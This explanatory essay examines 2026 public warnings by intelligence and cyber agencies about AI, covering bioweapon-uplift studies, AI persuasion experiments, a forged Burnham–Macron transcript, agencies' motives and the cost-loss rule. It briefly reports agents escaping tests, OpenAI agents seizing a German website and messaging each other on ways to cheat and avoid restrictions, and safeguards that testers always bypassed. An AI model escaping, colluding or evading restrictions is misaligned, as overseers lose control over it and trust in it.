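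Part of the difference comes from the audience. Metreweli gave the first speech inside MI6's London headquarters and addressed much of it to the British public, while in Doha she spoke to diplomats, who can act on a proposal for a hotline. The evidence had also changed. By December 2026 AISI had watched models break into its hardest simulated network, and agents had escaped from tests at two leading companies. No comparable public event explains the new wording on weapons. MI6 may have secret reasons for it, or Metreweli may have drawn on published studies.

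### How much models help non-experts with biology

In October, Ken McCallum of MI5 had ranked the possible misuses of AI. He gave the "greatest weight" to its potential to change the stakes on bioweapons, although he called that potential "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He said AI could give existing knowledge to people who have wanted such weapons for decades but have not managed to make them, or it could generate pathogens that nobody has seen before.

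McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. Its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities" (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*).

Most public research deals with the spread of existing knowledge, and the results depend heavily on the tasks researchers gave people. Models do very well on written questions. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 per cent correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their own specialities.

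Models also help people write plans. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure with a model and the internet as with the internet alone. Anthropic ran a similar trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent.

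Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk. The result fell just inside the acceptable range, with a wide margin of error, and Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of the review led by Yoshua Bengio, several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models could provide such help.

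"Could not rule out" is a weak claim, and the companies were judging their own products. A company may have reason to overstate the risk to make its model seem powerful, or to understate it to avoid the cost of extra safeguards.

Few researchers have tested whether AI help is useful in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted five harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The researchers judged success without knowing which group each participant was in.

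About four novices with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that means very little in a trial of this size. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered the novices, to 2.62, which would mean it helped them substantially.

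This trial is better evidence about novices than any written test, because the participants had to do the work with their hands. But it used models from mid-2025, several generations behind those of December 2026, so its result does not establish a limit on what current models can do. Repeating the trial with newer models would be more useful to governments than another set of exam questions.

Public evidence is more limited for chemical weapons than for biological weapons. Models also answer chemistry questions well, but most published trials with human participants concern biology.

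### From an answer to a weapon

A good answer is far from a weapon, according to Filippa Lentzos of King's College London. She told the *Guardian* that information is only one part of the problem and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain big barriers, Constantin reported. Know-how includes skills people learn by practice, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.

A simple model makes her point more precise. If a group must get past several barriers, and its chances at each are independent, its overall chance of success is

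*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>,

where each *p* is the chance of passing one barrier. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a group of novices has a one in five chance at each of the five barriers Lentzos mentioned. It then succeeds about once in 3,100 attempts. If AI solves the information problem completely, the group's chance rises fivefold but is still only about 1 in 600.

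Small amounts of help can add up, however. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of the five barriers, the overall chance of success would be about 5.4 times as high, slightly more than if AI removed one barrier entirely. Assuming equal help at every barrier is generous, because a chatbot's advice probably helps less with obtaining materials than with laboratory work. Still, the calculation shows why researchers should not dismiss a modest effect on a single task.

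Lentzos worries more about states and well-resourced groups than about novices, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". The same arithmetic supports her view. A skilled group with a four in five chance of passing each barrier succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. Perfect information would raise that to 41 per cent, a gain of 8 percentage points, compared with about a tenth of a point for the novices.

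McCallum expressed concern about "comparatively low sophistication actors", who might gain new abilities if AI companies' safeguards fail. The two views are compatible because novices gain less from AI in absolute terms, but there are many more of them, and they may be harder to deter than a government. The risk from novices therefore depends heavily on safeguards, which AISI's testers had always managed to bypass and which developers cannot enforce on open-weight models.

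History also suggests that the practical barriers are high. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. The case is only partly reassuring, because the cult then turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. It also spent years on mistakes that an expert adviser might have helped it correct.

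Autonomous weapons do not fit this pattern, because the AI is part of the weapon rather than a source of advice. MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and McCallum said AI-enabled drones added "a new twist". He did not describe the cases, but his account is still firmer evidence of present misuse than anything officials have said publicly about biological or chemical weapons.

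### How well AI changes minds

Experiments on persuasion have been much larger than those on biology, partly because they are cheaper and safer to run. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had AI models talk to voters before elections in three countries. In the United States in 2024, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

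In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues, including AISI researchers, tested how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues. They found that training a model to persuade could increase its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and that giving it a better strategy in its instructions could do so by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive models used many facts and figures, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

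Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. This fits poorly with the warnings, in which Metreweli spoke of "personalised manipulation" and McCallum of propaganda "tailored to the individual". On this evidence, a propagandist would gain more from a model trained to argue well than from personal data about each target. Such data might still help them decide whom to approach, which the experiments did not measure.

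The laboratory results probably overstate what a hostile campaign could achieve. The participants had agreed to join a study and read the replies, while a propagandist has to win strangers' attention, often while competing with people arguing the other side. However, a model can hold thousands of conversations at once, so even a small effect could matter in a close election.

Metreweli herself said Russia had been unable to sway elections in Moldova, Armenia or Serbia "despite large-scale covert interference", according to Kahawatungu. An intelligence chief has an interest in presenting an adversary as unsuccessful, and a campaign can shift votes without changing the winner. But her remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheap AI propaganda already decides elections.

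Her claim that AI drives mistrust is also broader than what these experiments tested, which was whether people changed their minds about a candidate or a policy. Someone can spread distrust without convincing anyone of a particular story, by making people doubt true reports as well as false ones.

### The fabricated call between Burnham and Macron

Metreweli's example of disinformation that week was a "completely fake" story about a call between Andy Burnham and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. On 1 December an anonymous user called Well-wisher81 posted a supposed transcript in Japanese and English on the publishing site Medium. The user had 18 followers and no other posts, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Fact check*. In the transcript, the two leaders agree to prolong the war in Ukraine until at least 2029 and to deprive Russia of Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic.

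Pro-Kremlin war bloggers had picked up the fake transcript of a call between the British and French leaders by the end of the next day, and Russian state news agencies cited one of the bloggers, Cole (2026) reported in *Fake Russia call between leaders of UK and France could fuel escalation*. On 3 December, President Putin's spokesman endorsed the transcript and Russia's foreign ministry said it would summon the British and French ambassadors. Britain and France issued a joint statement on 4 December calling Russia's promotion of the transcript "a new low for the Kremlin", according to Meduza's *France and Britain say Russia's fake transcript of a call* (2026).

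The transcript is almost certainly false. Nobody has produced any audio, and the English contains mistakes. The Japanese version spells the agency's name "MI-6", with a hyphen that is usual in Russian but not in English or Japanese. However, the Kyiv Independent found no clear evidence that the text came from a Russian disinformation network. Downing Street responded that it publishes summaries of all the prime minister's calls with world leaders. Those summaries help people check ordinary claims, but they won't persuade someone who believes the call was secret.

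No one has shown that AI was involved either, and IBTimes UK noted that Metreweli did not establish whether AI had produced the story. A chatbot could have written the transcript in seconds, but so could a person in an afternoon. The clumsy English is slight evidence that a current model did not write it, since such a model would normally avoid these errors. However, a forger might have added them or used a poor translation tool.

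Lower production costs would have made little difference. A post that almost nobody followed became an international dispute because state media and the Kremlin promoted it. *Russia pushes widely dismissed ‘transcript’ of French-British plot to help seize Kaliningrad* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Tatiana Stanovaya, an analyst of Russian politics, thought Moscow wanted a reason to push back against European participation in the Ukraine peace talks. Edward Lucas, a specialist on Russian foreign policy, told Cole that Russia might be preparing a pretext for escalation over Kaliningrad. Neither aim requires the British or French public to believe the transcript, so the persuasion experiments are a poor guide to the harm it could do.

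The episode supports Metreweli's warning about Russian disinformation, because Russian officials openly promoted the forgery, whoever wrote it. It should not count as AI-driven manipulation unless someone finds evidence that a model helped make or spread the forgery.

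## Why security agencies warn in public

The British government officially acknowledged MI6 only in 1992, and no serving chief gave a public speech until 2010. In Doha, its chief Blaise Metreweli explained her openness with a saying of the Prophet Muhammad, "Tell the truth, even if it is bitter", according to Yeni Şafak's Turkish report *İngiliz dış istihbarat servisi MI6 Başkanı Metreweli Doha Forumu'nda hadis okudu* (2026). But a duty to tell the truth is mainly a reason not to lie, and an agency can avoid lying by keeping quiet. An agency has to justify a public warning by showing that it does some good that a private briefing would not.

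### The case for speaking

Pieced together from the agencies' statements, the argument runs like this:

1. Most of the systems at risk belong to companies and individuals.
2. Owners spend too little on protection when they do not see the danger.
3. The agencies know something about the danger that the owners do not.
4. Telling the owners helps defenders more than attackers.
5. So the agencies should tell them, and because there are too many owners to brief privately, they should do it in public.

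A government can order changes to its own computers, but it usually has to persuade small firms to change theirs. ZDFheute's *BSI sieht höhere Gefahr für Cyberangriffe wegen KI* reports that small and medium-sized companies now account for 90 per cent of recorded ransomware cases, up from 80 per cent in 2024, according to Germany's cyber security agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

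Critics reply that governments have many weak systems of their own. *Cybercriminalité : la France se prépare à des attaques* (CNews, 2026) reports that the French cyber agency, ANSSI, counted 1,366 incidents in 2025, with 24 per cent in ministries and local authorities and another 34 per cent in education and research, which in France is largely public. ANSSI works mainly for the state and essential services, so it sees more of their incidents than of anyone else's, but the share is still large. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) quotes the *Financial Times* as complaining that the June statement did not make clear "what western governments themselves are doing". The complaint is fair, since the six officials promised nothing on their governments' behalf. It gives governments a reason to repair their own systems while still warning companies.

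Equipment makers share the responsibility. Markus Beckedahl, a German digital rights campaigner, told ZDFheute that many devices leave the factory with passwords such as "12345" that nobody changes. The Five Eyes officials called on suppliers to make products that are secure when the customer first switches them on.

Suppose a firm would lose £2 million in a serious breach and could halve the chance of one for £30,000 a year. If its directors put that chance at 2 per cent a year, they will expect the measure to save £20,000 a year and reasonably refuse to pay for it. If the true chance is 5 per cent, the expected saving is £50,000, so a warning they believe should change their decision. Claudia Plattner, head of the BSI, says many organisations overestimate their security, and her agency found that many smaller firms considerably underestimate the danger they face.

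Ignorance is only part of the problem. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that security often fails because the people who could prevent a loss are not the ones who suffer it. If customers bear three-quarters of the £2 million loss, the firm's expected saving is only £12,500 even when the chance of a breach is 5 per cent, so its directors could believe a warning and still refuse to pay.

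French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu admitted that for years officials had been tempted to spend the next euro on a new application instead of on protection, according to Boursorama's *La menace cyber à un niveau "grave et inédit"* (2026). Ministries had ANSSI to warn them throughout that time. Public warnings can correct a mistaken belief and make it harder for a board to plead ignorance later, but only a legal duty or a contract can make a firm pay for losses that fall on other people.

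Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst, argued in *Anticipating Surprise* that a warning achieves nothing until the people who can act on it receive and understand it. Richard Betts concluded in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in famous intelligence failures, the leaders who received the intelligence usually made the worst mistakes, rather than the people who collected it. In cyber security, many of the people who must act are company directors who never see a classified report.

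CyberScoop noted, though, that the June guidance was largely what experts had recommended for decades. If directors had ignored this advice from their own technical staff, they might ignore it from a spy agency too. In the text published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the officials said the measures "are not new, but are now urgent". That urgency gives directors a new reason to act, but its strength depends on what the officials know.

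### What agencies know that owners do not

The Five Eyes officials cited no secret sources. CyberScoop found that much of their reasoning matched what outside experts had been saying for months, so it is fair to ask what the agencies added.

Security agencies can see more than any single company. A national agency may notice the same strange login at ten companies and recognise a campaign, while each company sees only the login on its own network. Intelligence services may also know what attackers plan to do next. Even when officials know nothing extra, their agreement with public experts suggests that secret reporting does not contradict those experts.

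AI companies have become another source of evidence. A company knows what its models can do before release, which flaws they have found in other people's software, how its agents behave in internal tests, and which customers it has caught misusing its products. Much of this evidence exists only in the company's records. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to look for vulnerabilities and found several zero-day flaws in a major security product. Two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. An intelligence agency watching for state hackers could easily have missed these students.

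The encryption warning of 2 December also began with private disclosures by companies. Intelligence services have been working to get closer to the industry. In prepared remarks in June, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency had set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships to give companies a single point of contact, and admitted that the CIA had not always been easy to work with (Ratcliffe 2026). Metreweli said MI6's contact with the laboratories gave it "an unusual and privileged view" of AI, WGAU reported.

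Intelligence officers judge an informant by access and motive. An AI company has excellent access, but its strong commercial motives weaken it as a source. It also decides what to disclose and when, as in OpenAI's reported delay over the German website. An agency that can repeat a company's result itself, as AISI can with many cyber tests, has much better grounds for a warning than one that has only received a briefing.

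### What agencies have to leave out

Attackers also read public warnings, and although a general statement that AI speeds up attacks teaches them nothing, a technical notice is riskier. The FBI's November alert named a freely available attack tool, which some would-be criminals may not have known about. The NSA's list of algorithms led at least one cryptographer to guess which method had a weakness.

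The usual defense of public warnings is that skilled attackers already know what the warnings reveal, while most defenders do not. This argument is convincing for a tool criminals already use, since victims need to know what to look for. It is weaker for an undisclosed discovery, because a hint about where to look could save a rival months of searching. The NSA dealt with this by telling system owners what to do without explaining the finding.

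Software makers need time to write a patch, so researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker first and publish later, often after 90 days. Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said that owners had an average of 61 days in 2024 to close a known vulnerability before attackers used it, but only eight days in the second quarter of 2026. If an agency reveals a flaw too early, defenders now have about a week to fix it. But if the agency waits too long, someone else with a capable model may find the same flaw.

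Signals intelligence agencies sometimes stay silent about a flaw because they want to use it themselves, which is a less defensible reason. The NSA reportedly kept a weakness in Microsoft Windows secret for years because it was useful for spying. Thieves obtained the exploit and published it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt about a third of England's NHS trusts. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the attack, but many computer owners had not installed it. The case supports criticism of both the agency, for speaking too late, and the owners, for ignoring the fix.

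Agencies also have to protect their sources. In 1927 British ministers read out decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government then switched to a cipher that British codebreakers could not read. Ratcliffe followed the same rule on 5 December when an interviewer raised the possible smuggling of advanced American chips into China. He did not want to give "a classified answer in an unclassified setting", according to WSOC-TV's *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter*.

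Officials also worry about causing alarm. Speaking about autonomous AI in 2025, MI5's Ken McCallum was wary of hype but said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, according to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025). Metreweli told her audience in Doha that preparing for trouble was a way to fight anxiety, not a sign of pessimism.

Each of these limits is reasonable, but together they mean the public may be unable to tell a warning based on excellent secret evidence from one based on very little.

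### The precedents of Ukraine and Iraq

Between December 2021 and February 2022 the American and British governments repeatedly released intelligence about Russia's plans for Ukraine. They described the troop build-up, named a former Ukrainian MP whom Moscow was considering as a puppet leader, and said that Russia was preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. Russia denied planning to invade, then invaded on 24 February.

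The disclosures did not prevent the war, but they gave allies time to prepare sanctions and probably made Russia's pretexts less convincing. Outsiders could check part of the story because commercial satellites had photographed the troops. Officials were less accurate about how the war would go, and many expected Kyiv to fall within days. The warnings also had drawbacks for Ukraine, the country they were meant to help. In late January its president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy.

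Some French and German officials had doubted that Russia would attempt a full invasion, partly because they remembered Iraq. On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that claimed Iraqi forces could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. American officials made similar claims about Iraq's weapons before the invasion of March 2003, but inspectors later found no stockpiles.

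Lord Butler's official review, published in 2004, found that the British government's dossier on Iraq's weapons had left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was, so readers could think it fuller and firmer than it was. Butler concluded that the dossier should not have included the 45-minute claim without explaining what it referred to, which was probably short-range battlefield weapons. He found no deliberate distortion in the intelligence assessments. The American government's public paper also left out some of the doubt and disagreement in the classified estimate it was based on.

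Political scientists call this sort of failure threat inflation. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, in *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), use the term for leaders' attempts to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Chaim Kaufmann argued in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) that public debate had failed to expose the weak claims about Iraq partly because the White House controlled the intelligence and could release the parts that helped its case.

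Governments have less control over the evidence about AI and cyberattacks, because AISI publishes test results, security companies run their own tests, and victims report break-ins. The undisclosed encryption discoveries are more like the Iraqi case, because a few companies and agencies hold the evidence and nobody else can examine it. None of the strategic warnings about AI closely resembles the Ukrainian case, because none predicts a specific event that everyone will see within weeks, so the officials who give them will have to wait much longer to be proved right.

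The lesson about missing caveats applies to the warnings of 2026. Burnham's press release left out AISI's statement of uncertainty, and Metreweli spoke more confidently than AISI about recursive self-improvement. Neither change suggests intent to mislead, as caveats can disappear because each speaker wants to be clearer than the last.

### Less flattering motives

An agency's motives affect how much its audience can learn from a warning. Suppose a company director thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is serious. She believes the agency would warn her 90 per cent of the time if the danger were serious and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, a warning should raise her estimate to 43 per cent. If the agency gains so much from warnings that it would issue one 80 per cent of the time even without a serious danger, a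 warning should raise her estimate only to 22 per cent. The warning could still be true, but it would be nearly worthless as evidence.

An agency that wants a bigger budget can make its case to ministers in private, without exposing itself to public criticism, although critics often cite money as a motive for public warnings. After the French prime minister's warning in November, his government said that every ministry would have to spend at least 5 per cent of its digital budget on cyber security from 2027 and 10 per cent by 2030, according to the French technology site KultureGeek. The ministries will have to delay other digital projects to meet these targets. Metreweli called the gap between private spending on AI and AISI's budget astonishing, according to Infostart's Hungarian report *A brit titkosszolgálat feje az MI miatt aggódik* (2026), but AISI is not part of MI6, so she was not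 asking for money for her own service.

A second suspicion is that agencies warn so that nobody can blame them later. The Five Eyes officials gave this some support by writing that breaches "will occur" and that leaders who delay will face "avoidable risk", words they can point to after any large attack. But an agency that wanted only to protect itself would avoid predictions that could prove wrong. The officials wrote that the change would come in months, and the NCSC has made forecasts for 2028. Martin wrote that by mid-September vulnerability reports had reached record levels, but attacks had not yet risen in proportion. The June warning therefore looked premature, at least for a while.

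Support for a policy is the motive with the best evidence. On 12 June the American government used an export control to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. On 30 June Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of such models to "digital nuclear weapons". The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* called this comparison a tacit defence of the government's hard line. Politicians also use warnings to support policies. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, cited the Five Eyes statement as a reason for federal agencies and infrastructure operators to use advanced American models.

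In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Stops Judging, It Stops Mattering*, a teacher of strategic intelligence argued that congressional hearings on the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment had shown a system "drifting from analysis to affirmation". The article does not discuss AI, but it criticises Ratcliffe among other officials.

The subjects of the warnings also match government policy. The main American warnings of 2026 concerned cyberattacks and encryption, while British officials spoke about loss of control. Britain's prime minister, Burnham, wants an international agreement on AI, and the order of events suggests that officials helped to persuade him. McCallum raised loss of control in October 2025 without asking for any policy, and Burnham was still cautious in September 2026, two months before AISI wrote to him.

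The last suspicion is that agencies repeat the AI companies' marketing. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, and the Five Eyes officials urged companies to use AI in their defences, a use for which AI companies sell products. Ratcliffe made his nuclear comparison at an Amazon Web Services event where the company announced a $1 billion credit programme for American intelligence agencies.

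AISI's tests are good evidence against this, because its own staff ran them and did not have to rely on the companies' figures. Metreweli also asked for things that would cost the companies money or limit their freedom. She welcomed their promise of human supervision but said it "needs to be made concrete", according to LBC's *MI6 tracking 'potentially catastrophic risks' linked to AI*. China's intelligence chief, who has no reason to promote American products, named two American models as signs of a new cyber danger. He may have relied on the companies' own publications, so his warning shows that he took their claims seriously but doesn't show that he had checked them.

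### How governments differ

British officials have used the gravest language and have also asked for international cooperation. Metreweli said that no country could make AI safe alone and that a model released anywhere "can pose a risk everywhere", CBS News reported. President Trump has rejected international guardrails and made winning the AI race against China a priority, although American cyber agencies signed the Five Eyes statement and several have issued their own warnings.

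Ratcliffe replied to Metreweli on the day she spoke, saying that AI was "like any technology" and that people needed to make sure it was "properly directed". At the same event he said that whoever wins the technological race today will rule the world tomorrow. He again compared AI to nuclear weapons, and said that being the first nuclear power had let the United States shape world affairs for more than 75 years, according to Interfax's *Директор ЦРУ сравнил лидерство в ИИ с обладанием ядерным оружием*, a Russian report. He used the comparison to argue for staying ahead, although people who make it often want treaties and inspections.

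China's Ministry of State Security, which runs foreign intelligence and the secret police, has also warned in public. On 13 September its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article listing six risks from AI. He put political security first, writing that "hostile forces" could use AI to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk. He also discussed cyberattacks, espionage, foreign control of technology, social governance and war. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called the article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

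Chen did not mention existential risks or slower development, according to The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*. He wanted China to control key technologies itself, including advanced chips. Cowhig (2026) pointed out in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* that China is pushing AI into industry, government and daily life. Chen also said nothing about China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing denies conducting.

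Part of Chen's reasoning resembles the Western case for public warning. According to *中國國安部長：AI有影響中國政治安全及洩密風險*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, he complained that Chinese users with little security awareness put sensitive information into foreign AI products and called for regular published guidance for companies and government departments.

Four days later the ministry published an article on the messaging app WeChat about the OpenAI agents that had taken over a German website. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reported that the article described how the agents used more than 10,000 messages to share ways to cheat and avoid restrictions, and that it criticised the companies involved for not disclosing the incident promptly. The ministry had an obvious interest in embarrassing an American company, but its advice to limit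 agents' permissions and stop any that act without authorisation is sound. A Chinese AI governance framework issued the day after Chen's article also treats loss of control as a core risk.

Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks recent jumps in capability and "warning shots" have made AI a higher priority for the Chinese government. But he said the government still sees AI as a technology like electricity, which regulation can manage, rather than a "god-in-a-box" (Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026).

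German and French officials have mostly limited their warnings to cyberattacks. In August the BSI and Germany's domestic intelligence agency told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that they expected the threat to grow, but both stressed that AI also helps defenders. According to *German authorities warn of rise in AI-powered cyberattacks* (Towfigh Nia, 2026), the BSI added that the cost of computing had so far limited criminals' access to the most powerful models. In its annual report, the BSI later raised the official description of the threat from "tense" to "tense to critical".

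France's public warnings became more severe after an attack. In March ANSSI's head, Vincent Strubel, said that the country faced a persistent high tide of cyberattacks, not a tidal wave. On 12 October hackers interfered with refrigeration at almost 700 French supermarket sites, spoiling food and starting at least 15 fires. France blamed Iran. Strubel then told French radio that the threat had reached an intensity the country had never experienced, according to TV-SHENJA's Albanian-language report *Kreu i agjencisë franceze të sigurisë kibernetike paralajmëron për kërcënim kibernetik*. French officials said that AI was speeding up attacks, but that nobody had yet documented a large attack on France carried out entirely by AI.

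## When a warning justifies action

An agency can have good reasons to issue a warning and still leave its audience unsure how much to spend in response. Weather forecasters have studied this problem since the 1950s, because a farmer warned of possible frost has to decide whether to pay to cover the crop. They use a simple calculation called the cost-loss rule, which also works for cyberattacks.

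### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, and the harm has a probability of *p*. People who take the precaution pay *C* whatever happens. People who don't take it lose *pL* on average. The precaution is worth taking if *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*.

A firm that can spend £200,000 to prevent a £5 million loss should act if the chance of the loss is above 4 per cent. This threshold is the cost of prevention divided by the size of the loss.

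| Cost of precaution | Loss it would prevent | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | £5 million | 4% |
| £50,000 | £5 million | 1% |
| £1 million | £5 million | 20% |
| £200,000 | £1 million | 20% |
| £200,000 | £50 million | 0.4% |

The loss used in this calculation should include only the part that the precaution would prevent. If the £200,000 would prevent only half of the £5 million loss, the threshold doubles to 8 per cent. The probability also has to cover the same period as the precaution. If the money buys five years of protection, a 4 per cent chance over those five years is enough, or about 0.8 per cent a year.

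A firm that follows the rule will often take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If it acts whenever the chance of harm is 5 per cent, 19 times out of 20 no harm would have happened anyway. Outsiders could mistake these precautions for bad decisions.

A warning should change a decision only if it moves the estimated probability across the threshold for acting. A firm with a 4 per cent threshold should act if a warning raises its estimate from 3 to 6 per cent, but not if the warning raises it from 1 to 3. If the estimate goes from 10 to 30, the firm should have acted before the warning.

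Organisations have different thresholds for acting, so a single instruction can't suit them all. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack and tells every organisation to spend £200,000 on preparation. This is good advice for a hospital that would lose £50 million in an attack, but bad advice for a retailer that would lose £1 million. If the agency publishes its estimate, both can work out whether the spending is worthwhile.

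### Where the rule strains

The year's strategic warnings did not give the chance that any particular organisation would suffer harm. The NCSC did grade its forecasts by likelihood, but when it called an attack with AI-powered malware on British critical infrastructure by 2028 "highly likely", it was judging the chance of at least one such attack somewhere. If there were 1,000 operators and attackers hit one of them at random, each operator's chance of being hit would be below 0.1 per cent.

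Directors who don't know the probability can compare the range of experts' estimates with the firm's threshold. If the estimates range from 6 to 30 per cent, a firm with a 4 per cent threshold should act, whichever expert is right. If they range from 1 to 30 per cent, the firm might start with a cheaper precaution that has a threshold below 1 per cent and look for better evidence before it buys the expensive one. A firm that ignored probabilities and chose the option with the least bad worst case, as some people prefer, would spend £200,000 to avoid a £5 million loss even if the chance of the loss were one in a million.

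The rule also treats every loss as a sum of money that the firm can absorb. Good and bad luck even out over many decisions, but a bankrupt firm makes no more decisions. Suppose the firm is worth £6 million, and its directors care about proportional changes, so that they would mind falling from £6 million to £3 million as much as falling from £3 million to £1.5 million. The precaution would leave the firm with £5.8 million, and the loss would leave it with £1 million. The directors should then act if the chance is above

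ln(6 / 5.8) / ln(6 / 1) ≈ 1.9 per cent,

which is less than half of the original threshold.

The rule stops being useful for human extinction. As *L* grows without limit, *C* / *L* approaches zero, so almost any chance of extinction seems to justify almost any cost. The rule would then justify both a halt to AI research and a race to build defensive AI, though nobody can do both. For such harms, it is better to compare precautions by how much each would reduce the danger and whether people could reverse it if it proved a mistake.

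Waiting is also riskier when the harm is irreversible. A firm can put off a decision about damage it could repair later, but not one about encrypted records that an eavesdropper may already be copying.

Unknown probabilities matter much less if a precaution is useful whether or not the warning is right. If it has other benefits worth *B*, the threshold falls to

(*C* − *B*) / *L*.

Suppose the firm's £200,000 pays for tighter access controls, which also save it £150,000 by stopping ordinary break-ins. The threshold is then 1 per cent instead of 4. If those savings reach £200,000, the firm should buy the controls even if there is no warning.

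Several of the steps in the Five Eyes statement, such as limiting access and rehearsing for incidents, also help against attackers who don't use AI, so the officials could recommend them without giving a probability. But in the text that the NSA published, they also told leaders to deal with unsupported old systems, which they called "strategic liabilities". Replacing a factory's control equipment can cost millions, so its owner has a much greater need for a probability estimate.

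### Research on false alarms

LeClerc noted in his doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), that 40 per cent of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders as Hurricane Ike approached the American Gulf Coast in 2008. One possible reason is the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to warnings after several false alarms. Researchers usually measure false alarms by the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by the predicted event. The ratio for American tornado warnings is about 75 per cent.

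Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, adjusting for other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a measure of how much areas typically differ, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. They did not observe whether people took shelter, so some other difference between the areas could explain part of the result.

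For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone soon after 17 weather events and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The researchers estimated that the odds of acting were roughly 18 per cent lower where the ratio was 10 percentage points higher.

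But most of these people seemed not to have noticed the false alarms. Nearly 65 per cent rated their frequency as 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most areas. Their ratings also did not predict whether they acted. False alarms that people had not noticed probably did not teach them to distrust warnings, so something else about those counties may be responsible. Only 11 per cent of the households that the researchers tried to reach took part.

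Later work found weaker effects or none. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed about 4,160 adults in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false alarm ratio for tornado warnings did not predict whether people acted. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. About 58 per cent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, though people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The survey could easily have missed a real effect because the ratios varied so little between counties. They averaged about 87 per cent, and roughly 30 per cent of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false.

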